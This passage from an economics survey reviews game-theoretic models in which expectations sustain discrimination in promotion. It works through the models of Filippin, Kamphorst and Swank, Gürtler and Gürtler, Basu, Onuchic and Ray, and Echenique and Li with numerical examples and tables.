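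A quota also has to be very large before it exposes a false belief. When no employer is biased but B workers think most are, a quota of 50 percent lowers Δ for A workers from 0.5 to 0.25. This is still just above the 0.24 that less keen workers need, so every A worker keeps working hard. B workers win half the promotions, all of them assigned by the lottery, which is what they would expect if bias were widespread, so they keep holding back. A keen B worker now has a payoff of 0.525 and a keen A worker 0.515, because they have equal chances and the B worker saves the effort. The result resembles Coate and Loury's patronising equilibrium, except that B workers' low opinion of employers sustains it, rather than the employer's low opinion of B workers.

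Above 52 percent, the less keen A workers give up competing. The output of A workers then only equals that of B workers, and unbiased employers begin to promote some B workers without being forced to. B workers see their group win more promotions than the quota and their own beliefs can explain, and they realize that those beliefs were wrong. By then A workers and employers are worse off than before the quota, so Filippin expects them to resist it.

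These results depend a good deal on the lottery, which ignores output. If a firm instead reserved some jobs for B workers and had several candidates for each, those candidates would compete with one another, and even a biased employer would have to choose one of them, presumably the one with the highest output. With two B candidates, high effort would raise the chance of promotion by one half whatever they believed about bias, and at K = 1.2 that is enough to make everyone work hard. Reserving jobs would therefore end the loss of effort, though it might not change B workers' opinion of employers.

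Filippin accepts that the equilibrium is mathematically easy to undo. He suggests, among other things, free insurance that compensates B workers who work hard but are passed over. At K = 1.2, a payment of 0.01 would cover the whole loss, so any B worker who saw any chance of promotion would work hard. Half would be promoted, which would disprove the old belief, and the insurer could then withdraw. Unlike Coate and Loury's bonus for promotion, this payment goes to workers who are passed over. Filippin doubts that such schemes could be put into practice, not least because someone would have to verify effort.

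He concludes that the best policy is to change the minority's expectations directly, and suggests in passing that Gay Pride may do this for sexual minorities. But if employers are in fact biased, persuading B workers otherwise would lead them to make efforts that go unrewarded, and it is impossible to tell from promotion figures alone whether employers are biased.

### How much the argument assumes

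All B workers must share the error for it to persist. Suppose 5 percent of them know that employers are unbiased and work hard. Half of these win promotion, so B workers receive 2.5 percent of the jobs. The other B workers, who think only 20 percent of employers are unbiased, would have predicted 0.5 percent, and the discrepancy would reveal their mistake. Filippin acknowledges this and says it would be a serious problem if he were claiming that workers' expectations are the only cause of unequal outcomes, but he aims to isolate one cause among several. He adds that the error could survive some dissent if B workers were also mistaken about other things, or if workers differed in more ways, but he does not work out such a case in the 2003 paper. His survey evidence fits this requirement poorly, since it shows an average difference between men and women, not agreement among women.

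A workers, however, must not share the error. If they thought only 20 percent of employers were unbiased, they would see no point in high effort either. Both groups would produce the same output, unbiased employers would choose between them at random, and B workers would win half the promotions.

This makes it hard to see how the equilibrium could arise from real discrimination in the past. Suppose that 80 percent of employers were once biased, so that both groups held back, and that the bias then disappeared. B workers would start to win half the promotions, and everyone would see it. The equilibrium would arise only if A workers noticed the change first and began to work hard before B workers revised their beliefs. Perhaps A workers do hear sooner, through friends in management. Because the model is static, the question remains open.

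Another weakness is how employers are assumed to choose whom to promote. In the discriminatory outcome, every A worker works hard and every B worker holds back, whether or not they are keen, so first-period output doesn't indicate who will be more productive in the better job. An unbiased employer therefore expects the same from either and loses nothing by promoting the B worker. Promoting the worker with the higher output is only one of many best replies. If employers tossed a coin instead, B workers would discover that their expectations were wrong, and no worker would have a reason to compete.

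Filippin rules this out by assuming a fair contest in which more output never hurts, and many firms do have such a custom. A firm with a lasting reputation would also have good reason to keep the custom, because it motivates the next set of candidates. But the employers in the model meet new workers at random each round and have no reputation to protect. Indifferent employers can also put B workers at a disadvantage. In *Costless discrimination and unequal achievements in an experimental tournament*, Filippin and Guala (2013) saw people break ties in favour of their own group.

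For the same reason, Filippin has to assume that workers differ in their taste for work only in the second period, as if some became lazier once the promotion was settled. If these differences directly affected first-period effort, the employer could learn who liked work more before choosing whom to promote. Filippin says a more plausible model would give the same insights but require much more complicated mathematics.

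### Output as a sign of ability

Filippin (2009), in *Can Workers' Expectations Account for the Persistence of Discrimination?*, partly fixes the earlier model by giving an unbiased employer a reason to prefer the better performer. Workers now differ in ability, and the employer treats output as a signal of it. B workers who expect discrimination make less effort on average, so unbiased employers promote them less often, whereas in the earlier model they never promoted them. Filippin concludes that a minority's position may fail to improve even as the number of biased employers falls. He again finds that the mechanism persists under trial periods and quotas.

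Differences in ability create a new problem, which Filippin had foreseen in a footnote to the 2003 paper. Some B workers can now outperform their rivals and win. If workers could see who produced what in each contest and who then got the job, they could work out how employers treat a successful B worker, and the false belief would not survive. For the belief to last, workers must see only the totals for each group. Most published statistics on pay and promotion are of this kind, though people also see what happens to their own colleagues.

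An employer who understood that B workers hold back would also correct for it, because a B worker who produces as much as an A worker is probably abler and deserves the promotion. This correction would favour B workers and reduce the gap. In a version of the paper that Filippin presented in 2005, employers explain the unequal results with a statistical argument about the groups, and A workers can believe that their own group is abler. Employers who attribute B workers' lower output to lower ability have no reason to make the correction. Each party explains the same results wrongly, but the employers' explanation does not affect whom they promote, so the workers' expectations alone still cause the gap.

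Workers can also misjudge their own ability. Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler (2025), in *Overconfidence and gender gaps in career outcomes*, start from evidence that men are more overconfident than women. In their model, overconfident workers work harder, win promotion more often and earn more at every level, even though those promoted are less able on average than other promoted workers. They also gain skills on the job through the extra effort, so part of their advantage comes to reflect real ability.

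## Managers who confirm what employees expect, 2013–2023

In Filippin's model, workers' expectations change only their own effort, and employers promote whoever produces more. Expectations can also change the promotion decision. A manager who dislikes neither candidate, and knows which one is better, may still choose the weaker one because everyone expects it and a surprise would do harm.

### The cost of disappointing the favourite

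*Don't Demotivate, Discriminate* (Kamphorst and Swank, 2014) begins with the example of Pete, who is retiring from a small family business and must hand it over to his son John or to an equally junior colleague. Pete knows how good each of them is, but they are unsure of their own abilities. If both expect Pete to prefer his son, they learn little about their abilities when he chooses John. If Pete chose the colleague, John would conclude that he is very bad at the job and lose motivation. Pete may therefore choose John for the good of the business, even if the colleague is better.

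In the model, a manager gives a major task to one of two employees and a minor task to the other. Their abilities, a₁ and a₂, are equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The manager sees both abilities, but the employees see neither. Each employee's output is ability times effort. Effort e lowers the employee's utility by e²/2, and employees care about what they contribute, so their best effort equals the ability they think they have. Suppose first that the two tasks are equally important. The assignment then affects output only through what the employees learn from it.

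Write E(a₁|2) for the ability that employee 1 expects to have after seeing the major task go to employee 2, and so on. The manager gives the task to employee 1 if that produces at least as much:

a₁E(a₁|1) + a₂E(a₂|1) ≥ a₁E(a₁|2) + a₂E(a₂|2).

This simplifies to a rule, a₁ ≥ t × a₂, where

t = [E(a₂|2) − E(a₂|1)] / [E(a₁|1) − E(a₁|2)].

The top of the fraction measures how much the decision changes employee 2's confidence, and the bottom measures how much it changes employee 1's. If the decision changes employee 1's confidence more, t is below 1 and the rule favours him.

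The employees' confidence depends in turn on the rule they think the manager follows. If they expect some t no greater than 1, averaging over all the pairs of abilities that fit each decision gives

- E(a₁|1) = (3 − t²)/(6 − 3t) and E(a₁|2) = t/3
- E(a₂|1) = (3 − 2t)/(6 − 3t) and E(a₂|2) = 2/3.

With these values, the manager's best rule is 1/(3 − 2t). An equilibrium requires this to equal the t that the employees expected, which happens at t = 1/2 and t = 1. Swapping the employees gives a third equilibrium, at t = 2. (The manager could also assign the task at random in equilibrium, but Kamphorst and Swank consider only rules that depend on ability.)

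| | Impartial, t = 1 | Employee 1 favoured, t = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the major task, 1 / 2 | 50% / 50% | 75% / 25% |
| Employee 1's expected ability with the major / minor task | 0.67 / 0.33 | 0.61 / 0.17 |
| Employee 2's expected ability with the major / minor task | 0.67 / 0.33 | 0.67 / 0.44 |
| Average payoff, 1 / 2 | 0.139 / 0.139 | 0.144 / 0.130 |
| Average total output | 0.556 | 0.546 |

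At t = 1/2, employee 2 gets the major task only if she is more than twice as able as employee 1. If she gets it, employee 1 learns that his ability is below one half, and his estimate falls to one sixth. If he gets it, she learns much less, because even with the highest possible ability she would not have gotten the task half the time. The decision changes his confidence by 0.44 and hers by 0.22, so the manager gives his ability twice the weight of hers, as both employees expected.

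Suppose the man's ability is 0.4 and the woman's is 0.6. If the manager chooses him, total output is 0.51. If the manager chooses her, it is only 0.47, because he nearly stops trying. The manager therefore does best by choosing him, given what the employees expect. If both employees had expected an impartial decision, the manager would have chosen her and output would have been 0.53.

The manager's favouritism has a limit because confidence is worth little in someone with little ability. If employees expected a rule harsher than t = 1/2, the manager would respond with a milder one.

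### Why the impartial rule unravels

The manager's best rule depends on what employees expect. If they suspect a slight bias and expect t = 0.95, the best rule is t = 0.91. Once they expect 0.91, the best rule falls to 0.85, and further rounds lower it to 0.76 and then 0.68. The impartial equilibrium is unstable because each round near it roughly doubles the bias. The discriminatory equilibrium at t = 1/2 is stable because each round near it halves the remaining distance.

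The impartial rule is best for the manager because employees learn the most about their abilities under it, so effort goes where it is most productive. It also gives the two employees the highest combined payoff, although each would prefer some bias in their own favour. The manager would like to commit to impartiality in advance. But once the employees expect a favourite, an unprejudiced manager gets more output by breaking that promise than by keeping it.

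However, discrimination reduces output by less than 2 percent. Promoting by seniority, from which employees learn nothing about ability, would reduce output to 0.5. The discriminatory manager therefore keeps five-sixths of the benefit of an informative decision, and rival firms would put little pressure on the manager to change.

Any visible difference between employees can start this kind of discrimination. In one of Kamphorst and Swank's examples, employees think the manager favours a colleague who shares her love of red wine. The law can forbid favouritism towards men but hardly towards wine drinkers, and if a firm stops favouring men, Kamphorst and Swank expect another form of favouritism to replace it. A manager might even discriminate against his own son if he has a reputation for hating nepotism.

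### Which workplaces are most at risk

Discrimination weakens when the tasks differ more in importance, because the manager then cares more about who does the major task and less about the morale of whoever does the minor one. If ability and effort produce 10 percent more in the major task, t rises from 0.5 to 0.78, and the favourite's chance of getting it falls from 75 to 61 percent. Once the difference reaches about 22 percent, the discriminatory equilibria disappear and the impartial equilibrium becomes stable. A firm can therefore sometimes prevent this kind of discrimination by redesigning jobs.

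Researchers could test the theory at firms with an up-or-out rule, under which anyone who misses promotion must leave. The manager then has no reason to protect the loser's morale, so this kind of discrimination should not occur. By contrast, Kamphorst and Swank argue that a manager who disliked one group would discriminate especially severely under such a rule. In their model, the manager sometimes knowingly promotes the weaker candidate, which an employer in Coate and Loury's model never does.

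Shared prejudice makes the discrimination worse. Suppose both employees believe that men's abilities range up to 1.1 and women's only up to 1. In equilibrium t is then 0.4, so the woman has to be more than two and a half times as able as the man to get the task. This holds even if the belief is false, because effort depends on what employees believe about themselves, whatever the manager knows. If men and women actually have the same range of abilities, the man gets the task 80 percent of the time. With any such prejudice, the impartial rule is no longer an equilibrium. If men's supposed advantage exceeds about 6 percent, the equilibria that favour the woman disappear too.

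Discrimination is also stronger where employees are more likely to have high ability, as they might be in a firm that hires only top graduates, because a favourite who thought well of himself has more confidence to lose. It is weaker, and can vanish, where most people expect to have little ability.

The theory depends heavily on the assumption that employees learn about their ability only from the assignment. Praise alone would not change this, since the manager has the same reason to praise everyone. But a manager who could prove to a disappointed favourite that the decision was close would have less reason to favour him. Experienced staff who already know how good they are would also react less to the decision. The model describes a single decision. A manager who expects to make many promotions might accept some lost output at first to build a reputation for fairness, though Kamphorst and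 Swank do not study this.

### Promotion as news to other firms

Rival firms also learn from a promotion. *Promotion signaling, discrimination, and positive discrimination policies* (Gürtler and Gürtler, 2019) models an employer who learns a worker's ability during the first period of employment, while other firms see only whether the worker is promoted. Those firms offer promoted workers more, and the employer has to match their offers. Because each promotion raises the wage bill, the employer promotes too few people. Michael Waldman had found this effect in 1984.

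Let a worker of ability a produce c₁ + d₁a in the junior job and c₂ + d₂a in the senior job, where ability matters more in the senior job. A worker who stays with the same firm produces 1 + S times as much in the second period, because of what he has learned there. The employer promotes everyone above a threshold T, at which the extra output just covers the extra pay:

(1 + S) × [c₂ − c₁ + (d₂ − d₁)T] = pay if promoted − pay if not promoted.

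Pay depends on the average ability that other firms expect in each job. If they expect a high promotion threshold, they assume promoted workers are exceptional and offer them high pay. The employer then promotes only exceptional workers because promotion raises pay so much, and the expectation comes true. Expecting a lower threshold can be self-fulfilling in the same way, so two identical groups can face different thresholds.

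Gürtler and Gürtler give a numerical example in an earlier version of their paper. The junior job yields about 1 whoever does it, the senior job yields 1.57 times ability, and S is 0.57. Half of workers have ability below 0.1, three-eighths are between 0.7 and 0.85, and one-eighth are above 0.95. They report equilibrium thresholds of 0.815 and 0.845. The second is unstable, but their equation also has a stable solution at about 0.852, which they do not report.

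Suppose promotion requires an ability of at least 0.815 in group A and 0.852 in group B. About 21 percent of A workers are promoted, compared with 12.5 percent of B workers. A worker with an ability of 0.83 would be promoted in group A but not in group B. Promoted B workers earn more than promoted A workers (1.53 against 1.44) because other firms know how selective the employer is, but average pay is still lower in group B (1.07 against 1.09).

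Other firms hold the self-fulfilling expectation, and workers don't choose their effort. An impartial equilibrium, with a threshold of 0.815 for both groups, survives a small disturbance. Group B would slip to the worse outcome only if other firms began to expect a threshold above 0.845, which corresponds to a promotion rate below 14 percent. A workers gain nothing from B's bad position, as in Coate and Loury's model.

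### Winners and losers under a quota

Gürtler and Gürtler treat a quota as an order to lower the threshold for one group, and consider only cases with a single equilibrium. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ability a is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the junior job yields 6 + a, the senior job yields 11a, and S is 0.75. Without a quota, the employer promotes workers with ability above 0.8.

| | No quota | Quota of 40% | Quota of 80% |
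|---|---|---|---|
| Share promoted | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Pay if promoted | 9.9 | 8.8 | 6.6 |
| Pay if not promoted | 6.4 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Average pay | 7.1 | 7.3 | 6.5 |

A quota of 40 percent raises the pay of workers with an ability between 0.6 and 0.8 from 6.4 to 8.8. Everyone else in the group earns less. The most able fifth would have been promoted anyway, but other firms now think they are less able. The least able 60 percent are still not promoted, and other firms conclude that they must be weak if they failed even with a quota. Average pay rises because 0.6 is the ability at which a worker becomes more productive in the senior job. In this example, average pay would be lower with a quota above 60 percent than with no quota.

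These results apply to people already employed when the quota takes effect. For later recruits, firms competing for them adjust starting pay, so their total career pay depends on how efficiently firms promote. Gürtler and Gürtler conclude in the published version that all targeted workers benefit in the long run, though in the earlier version they warned that a quota that pushes the threshold too low would reduce workers' total pay.

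They cite Marianne Bertrand and colleagues' study of Norway's quota for women on company boards. Before the quota, joining a board raised annual earnings by 9.4 percent for women and 4.6 percent for men. Afterward, the gain was 8 percent for women and 10 percent for men. Both changes are in the direction the model predicts, although a board seat is not quite the same as a promotion within a firm.

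### Employers who follow one another

In *Discrimination as Focal Point*, Basu (2017) looks instead at what employers expect of other employers. His theory applies when doing one job makes a person better at another. In his example, one employer needs someone to look after a lawn and another wants to lend money. A worker with a loan can buy fertiliser and do the lawn well, and a worker with the lawn contract is more likely to repay the loan. Each employer therefore does better by choosing the same person as the other, but must guess whom the other will choose. A group label can become a focal point, a choice people settle on because each expects the others to make it.

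Suppose two employers each choose one of four workers, two white and two Black. Each employer earns 2 if they choose the same person and 1 otherwise. If both ignore race and choose at random, they match a quarter of the time and earn 1.25 each on average. If both choose at random from only the white workers, they match half the time and earn 1.5 each on average. If they favour different groups, they never match and each earns 1. The game has three equilibria, in which both employers ignore race, both favour white workers, or both favour Black workers.

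If one employer ignores race, the other earns 1.25 whatever he does, so he has no incentive either to ignore race or to discriminate. But if there is even a 1 percent chance that the first employer favours white workers, the second does slightly better by favouring them too. A small doubt about the other employer is therefore enough to end the impartial equilibrium, but not either of the discriminatory ones.

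Unlike Kamphorst and Swank's manager, Basu's employers gain from discrimination, so competition does not erode it and affirmative action lowers output. Basu thinks a fairer distribution may be worth the lost output. As an alternative, he suggests letting the favoured group do the work and taxing its members to support the others.

Basu adds that favouring a small group earns employers more, because they are more likely to choose the same member. With the payoffs above, each employer earns 1.1 by favouring a group of 10 and 1.02 by favouring a group of 50. Basu argues that this helps explain why it is hard to raise the standing of women, who make up half the population. The argument is unconvincing, since men make up the other half and employers have favoured them for centuries.

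Employers would earn even more, 2 each, if they agreed on one person. Basu replies that people can't keep track of so many individuals. That is plausible in a large market of strangers, but much less so inside a firm, where managers know the candidates and can ask one another whom they plan to choose. His theory therefore fits hiring better than promotion. Daskalova's *Discrimination, Social Identity, and Coordination* reports some experimental support for the general idea. People did not favour candidates from their own group when choosing alone, but strongly favoured them when choosing jointly with another member of that group.

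### Credit for joint work

Promotion often depends on joint work. In *Signaling and Discrimination in Collaborative Projects*, Onuchic and Ray (2023) study how observers divide the credit for such work and how the observers' expectations affect which ideas people share.

Two potential partners each have an idea. Each partner is either strong or weak, and strong people tend to have better ideas. They see both ideas and work together only if both want to. A joint project is worth more than either solo project, but observers see only the joint result and have to guess who contributed what. Each partner cares about the project's value and about reputation, the probability observers assign to that person being strong. Someone who would supply nearly all of a joint project prefers to work alone and get the credit, so each partner agrees to collaborate only if the quality of their own idea is below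 some limit.

This example takes its distribution of ideas from one of Onuchic and Ray's, but the weights on project value and reputation are invented. Half of people are strong, and their ideas are worth 1 on average, while weak people's ideas are worth 0.25 on average. Two partners have ideas that add up to a joint project worth 3. Each partner values a unit of the project at 0.1 and a perfect reputation at 1. In the impartial equilibrium, they collaborate when each contributes an idea worth between 0.75 and 2.25, and observers then think each has a 92 percent chance of being strong.

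Suppose observers are slightly biased and put the chance at 93 percent for A and 91 percent for B. A becomes willing to share better ideas, and B starts to keep good ideas for solo work. The resulting joint projects would justify about 94 percent for A and 90 percent for B, so the observers' error has doubled. If observers keep updating, they reach an equilibrium in which the two collaborate only when A supplies at least 2.4 of the 3. After a joint project, observers are then almost certain that A is strong and give B only a 35 percent chance of being strong, which is lower than if they had seen nothing.

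Onuchic and Ray call an equilibrium fragile if a small bias grows in this way. They prove that, when ideas simply add up, the only impartial equilibrium is fragile if people care enough about reputation and the project's value is in a certain range. For several common distributions of ideas, this range includes all sufficiently high values. The impartial equilibrium can survive if people care more about the work itself, or if observers start with a very low opinion of both partners.

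B, the partner who gets less credit, can still be better off, because B brings poor ideas to joint projects and shares in A's good ones. In the example, the chance to collaborate adds 0.08 to B's average payoff and 0.007 to A's, compared with 0.047 for each in the impartial equilibrium. Their average reputations do not change, because observers who give B little credit for joint work give B more credit for good ideas developed alone.

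This result depends on every gain in reputation being equally valuable. If promotion requires observers to be confident enough that a person is strong, A is more likely to meet a moderate requirement and B a very high or very low one. B may also lose by belonging to a small minority, whose members mostly have to work with people from the favoured group. The majority has more partnerships within its own group, which is an advantage if such partnerships are more valuable on average.

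Observers could divide credit more accurately if they knew who contributed more. Ray and Arthur Robson proposed that co-authors list their names by merit when one did clearly more, and in an openly random order when their contributions were close. Onuchic and Ray show that such a rule can make both partners better off. A strict order of merit would work less well, because two people with almost equal ideas might refuse to collaborate for fear of coming second.

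## Limited attention and the employer's preferred equilibrium, 2022–2025

In the models so far, the employer does not choose how good his information is. Phelps assumed a noisier test for one group, Coate and Loury assumed the same test for everyone, and Kamphorst and Swank's manager knew both candidates' abilities. Real managers decide how closely to look at each candidate, and looking takes time. The theory of rational inattention, which the economist Christopher Sims began in 2003, treats attention as a limited resource that people choose how to use. They seek precise information only where it is likely to change what they do.

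*Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination* (Echenique and Li, 2022) applied this idea to the promotion game. If an employer expects one of two identical workers to make less effort, he looks mainly for signs that this worker has clearly outdone the other. That gives the worker he doubts less reason to make an effort, so his expectation comes true. Arrow's self-fulfilling belief thus produces the uneven information that Phelps had to assume. The final version, published in the *Journal of the European Economic Association* in 2025, shows that the employer may earn more from this arrangement than from treating the two alike.

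### The game

Michael (m) and Wendy (w) compete for one promotion, worth 1 to the winner. Each chooses high effort, at a cost C, or low effort, at no cost. A worker is productive with probability H after high effort and L after low effort. The employer gains 1 from promoting a productive worker and nothing from promoting an unproductive one. He sees neither effort nor productivity unless he pays attention.

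Let d be m's productivity minus w's. It is 1 if only m is productive, −1 if only w is, and 0 if they are equally productive. The employer needs to know only d to choose well, so he has no reason to learn anything else. His strategy therefore consists of three numbers, π(1), π(0) and π(−1), which are m's chances of promotion when m is more productive, equally productive and less productive than w. He would set π(1) = 1 and π(−1) = 0 if he observed d perfectly, and would have to give m the same chance in all three cases if he learned nothing about d.

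The employer's payoff is the average productivity of the person he promotes, minus λI. Here λ is the attention cost, the price of a unit of information, and I is the number of units he buys. Echenique and Li measure I by mutual information, a standard measure of how far one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If π̄ is m's overall chance of promotion, then

I = average of h(π(d)) − h(π̄), where h(x) = x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x).

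This is zero if π(d) is the same for every d, and it grows as the three chances differ more. Learning for certain how a fair coin landed would cost 0.69λ.

The employer and the workers choose at the same time, and the workers can't see how he will judge them. Echenique and Li intend this to represent the subjective appraisals that many promotions depend on.

An equilibrium is impartial if the employer's strategy satisfies

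π(d) = 1 − π(−d) for every d.

In other words, m's chance of promotion when he is ahead equals w's chance when she is ahead, and each wins half the ties. Chances for m of 0.92 when ahead, 0.50 when tied and 0.08 when behind meet this condition, but chances of 0.95, 0.63 and 0.12 do not.

### Where the employer looks

Suppose the employer knows how hard each worker tries in equilibrium. He raises m's chance of promotion at each value of d until the gain in productivity equals the price of the extra attention:

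d = λ × [ln(π(d)/(1 − π(d))) − ln(π̄/(1 − π̄))].

Rearranging gives m's odds of promotion in each case:

π(d)/(1 − π(d)) = π̄/(1 − π̄) × e^(d/λ).

The employer therefore starts from m's overall odds. He multiplies them by γ = e^(1/λ) if m is ahead, divides them by γ if m is behind, and leaves them unchanged if the two are level. The less effort attention takes, the larger γ is and the more his decision depends on who is ahead.

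The overall odds have to be consistent with the three cases they average. If m is ahead with probability a and behind with probability b, this requires

π̄/(1 − π̄) = (γa − b)/(γb − a).

When both workers make the same effort, a equals b, so the odds are even and the employer's best strategy is impartial. When m works harder, a exceeds b and the odds favour him. If attention is so difficult that γ is no larger than a/b, the employer stops looking and always promotes m.

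The bias shows most clearly in ties. Two equally productive workers are worth the same to the employer, so he loses nothing by promoting m in more than half of them. He then doesn't have to distinguish carefully between m being ahead and a tie, and can focus most of his attention on the one case in which promoting m would be a mistake.

### When each worker makes the effort

Let X = π(1) − π(0) be what m gains by being ahead rather than level, and Y = π(0) − π(−1) what he gains by being level rather than behind. If w is unproductive, becoming productive is worth X to m, because it turns a tie into a lead. If w is productive, it is worth Y. High effort raises the chance of becoming productive by H − L, so m chooses it when

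(1 − μ_w)X + μ_w Y ≥ c, where c = C/(H − L)

and μ_w is w's chance of being productive. For w the two rewards change places. She gains X by drawing level with a productive m and Y by overtaking an unproductive one, so she works when

μ_m X + (1 − μ_m)Y ≥ c.

Under an impartial strategy, X and Y both equal (γ − 1)/(2(γ + 1)). Both workers make a high effort if this is at least c, and neither does if it is less. The switch comes at the attention cost

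λ* = 1 / ln[(1 + 2c)/(1 − 2c)].

An impartial equilibrium therefore always exists, with high effort when attention is cheap and low effort when it is expensive.

If m works and w doesn't, the employer's best strategy makes Y larger than X, in the ratio a/b. With a = H(1 − L) and b = L(1 − H), the two effort conditions simplify to

- m works: X × (1 − L)/(1 − H) ≥ c
- w does not: X × H/L ≤ c.

X shrinks as λ rises and attention becomes harder. A discriminatory equilibrium can exist only if λ is low enough for X to motivate m, but high enough that X doesn't motivate w as well.

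There is room between them only if H + L is greater than 1, so workers usually succeed. The biased strategy mainly punishes m for falling behind. That threat is serious if even a worker who makes little effort is often productive. The strategy also rewards w for overtaking m, but this matters little to her if m rarely fails. If success were rare, the bias would motivate w more than m and would not be self-fulfilling.

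Echenique and Li also assume that c is less than H(1 − H)/(a + b). With c this low, w would choose high effort if the cost of attention were close to zero. This assumption separates their mechanism from Arrow's, in which identical groups can get stuck in different equilibria no matter how well employers observe workers.

### A worked example

Suppose high effort raises the chance of being productive from 0.6 to 0.7 and costs 0.043, so c is 0.43. If only m exerts high effort, he is ahead 28 percent of the time, behind 18 percent and tied 54 percent. The formulas give discriminatory equilibria for attention costs between about 0.277 and 0.408. The impartial equilibrium switches from high to low effort at an attention cost of about 0.387.

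The table compares the equilibria at two attention costs, one on each side of that switch. Rounding explains any small discrepancy.

| | λ = 0.30, impartial | λ = 0.30, discriminatory | λ = 0.40, impartial | λ = 0.40, discriminatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, m / w | High / high | High / low | Low / low | High / low |
| m's chance if ahead / level / behind | 0.97 / 0.50 / 0.03 | 0.98 / 0.62 / 0.05 | 0.92 / 0.50 / 0.08 | 0.95 / 0.63 / 0.12 |
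| Value of high effort, m / w (cost 0.0430) | 0.0466 / 0.0466 | 0.0482 / 0.0422 | 0.0424 / 0.0424 | 0.0434 / 0.0380 |
| Overall chance of promotion, m / w | 50% / 50% | 62% / 38% | 50% / 50% | 63% / 37% |
| Productivity of the promoted worker | 0.896 | 0.864 | 0.804 | 0.845 |
| Cost of attention | 0.068 | 0.072 | 0.082 | 0.074 |
| Employer's payoff | 0.827 | 0.792 | 0.722 | 0.771 |
| m's payoff | 0.457 | 0.574 | 0.500 | 0.585 |
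| w's payoff | 0.457 | 0.383 | 0.500 | 0.372 |

At 0.30, the employer does better by treating the two workers alike, because both then work. At 0.40, an impartial employer can't motivate either of them. Discrimination gets one to work, and the employer earns 0.049 more. About five-sixths of this gain comes from m's higher productivity and the rest from using less attention. Judging the workers also takes the most attention when both make low effort, since neither is the obvious choice and one is often better than the other.

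At an attention cost of 0.40, the employer has no interest in ending discrimination, whereas in Coate and Loury's model discrimination always costs the employer money. Cain's doubt that people would keep acting against their own interest therefore doesn't apply here. The employer resembles Winter's, who pays identical workers unequally to guarantee that they all work, but in this model the inequality gets only one of them to work.

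Both kinds of equilibrium are stable, except at the thresholds. Workers choose between only two effort levels, so a small change in the employer's beliefs doesn't change their choices.

### Who gains from discrimination

The employer always ranks the impartial equilibrium with high effort first, the discriminatory equilibrium second and the impartial equilibrium with low effort last. The favoured worker, m, likes the discriminatory equilibrium best and the impartial one with high effort least, because there both workers work hard and their efforts cancel out. The other worker, w, likes the impartial equilibrium with low effort best and the discriminatory one least.

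So m gains from discrimination at any attention cost and w loses, while the employer is on w's side below λ* and on m's side above it. (The summary of these preferences in Echenique and Li's 2024 preprint swaps the two ranges. It compares discrimination with the high-effort equilibrium above λ*, where that equilibrium doesn't exist. A diagram in their 2023 draft has the ranges the right way round.)

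The sum of the three payoffs is slightly higher under discrimination at both attention costs in the example (1.749 against 1.741, and 1.728 against 1.722). This is weak support for discrimination, because the sum counts a unit of w's lost prospects as equal to a unit of the employer's profit, and Echenique and Li say the result depends on how much weight each party gets.

### How special the result is

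In the abstract of the published article, Echenique and Li (2025) say that the employer likes the discriminatory equilibrium best when the cost of attention is moderate, the cost of effort is low, and workers who make the effort usually turn out to be productive. The range is narrow in the worked example, where the employer prefers discrimination only when λ is between 0.387 and 0.408. If the cost of effort were below about 0.037, there would be no such range, because discriminatory equilibria would exist only where both workers already make the effort in the impartial equilibrium. If it were above about 0.046, the example would violate the assumption that w works when attention is nearly free.

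For the employer to prefer discrimination, effort must also have only a modest effect on the chance of success. If effort raised that chance from 0.6 to 0.8, the employer would not prefer discrimination at any effort cost that satisfies the assumptions.

Echenique and Li use those chances, 0.8 and 0.6, to illustrate how a biased strategy affects incentives when λ is 0.3. They calculate that high effort is worth 0.098 to m and 0.081 to w, so only m works if the cost of effort lies between the two. The figure for w should be about 0.065. Their formula gives 0.081 only if m's chance of success is 0.6, but in the example he is working, so his chance is 0.8. The correction widens the range of costs at which only m works, so the illustration still holds. Every cost in the original range, between 0.081 and 0.098, violates the model's assumption, which here requires a cost below 0.073. With the corrected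 figure, costs between 0.065 and 0.073 meet that assumption and still lead only m to work.

The finding that discriminatory equilibria exist is more robust than the finding that the employer prefers them. In the main example, they exist across a wide range of attention costs, from 0.277 to 0.408, but the employer would be better off without them over most of that range.

### Why cheaper attention can make things worse

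Suppose the players always reach the employer's preferred equilibrium, an assumption Echenique and Li think is reasonable when he can shape expectations. At an attention cost of 0.45, neither worker tries and each has an even chance of promotion. If the cost falls to 0.40, the employer can motivate one worker but not both, so he discriminates, and worker w's payoff drops from 0.50 to 0.37. If the cost falls further, to 0.35, he can motivate both, and the discrimination ends.

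If expectations are slow to change, discrimination that m and w already expect can last until the attention cost falls below 0.277. As this cost falls from 0.408 to 0.277, w's chance of promotion rises only from 37.1 to 38.5 percent. A firm could therefore make appraisal much easier and see almost no change, and then a small further improvement could end the discrimination.

Echenique and Li connect this to training that tells managers to slow down and rely on facts rather than instinct. Psychologists who reviewed such programmes found little convincing evidence that they work. If the programmes make attention easier, the model predicts mixed results, because the effect depends on where a firm starts. This could explain the reviewers' finding, but there are simpler explanations: managers may forget a short course or ignore it.

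The model partly supports Cain's view that employers can overcome this kind of discrimination by watching people work. When the attention cost is positive but very small, the only equilibrium is the impartial one. The 2023 draft treats a cost of exactly zero the same way, but that case is an exception. An employer who observes everything at no cost doesn't care who wins a tie, so he could give every tie to m. In the worked example, high effort would then be worth 0.06 to m and 0.03 to w, so m would work and w would not. Any positive attention cost, however small, rules this out because it leads the employer to give m about 61 percent of the ties, and at that rate w finds effort worthwhile.

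### An equal-promotion quota

Suppose a government quota requires m and w to have equal chances of promotion on average, so that π̄ = 1/2. The impartial equilibria already meet this requirement and are unaffected. Echenique and Li prove that no other equilibrium exists under the quota, so it removes discrimination without creating anything like Coate and Loury's patronising equilibrium.

To see why, suppose that m still worked and w still didn't. The employer would want to promote m more often, but the quota would stop him. He would have to favour w when the two were level, as if someone were paying him a subsidy for each promotion of w. In the example with λ at 0.40, a subsidy of about 0.10 has this effect. The employer's best strategy then changes as follows.

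| λ = 0.40, m working and w not | Without a quota | With a quota |
|---|---|---|
| m's chance if ahead / level / behind | 0.95 / 0.63 / 0.12 | 0.90 / 0.44 / 0.06 |
| Value of high effort to m (cost 0.0430) | 0.0434 | 0.0413 |
| Value of high effort to w (cost 0.0430) | 0.0380 | 0.0440 |

The quota reverses the incentives, so m would stop working and w would start. The expected efforts can't be an equilibrium.

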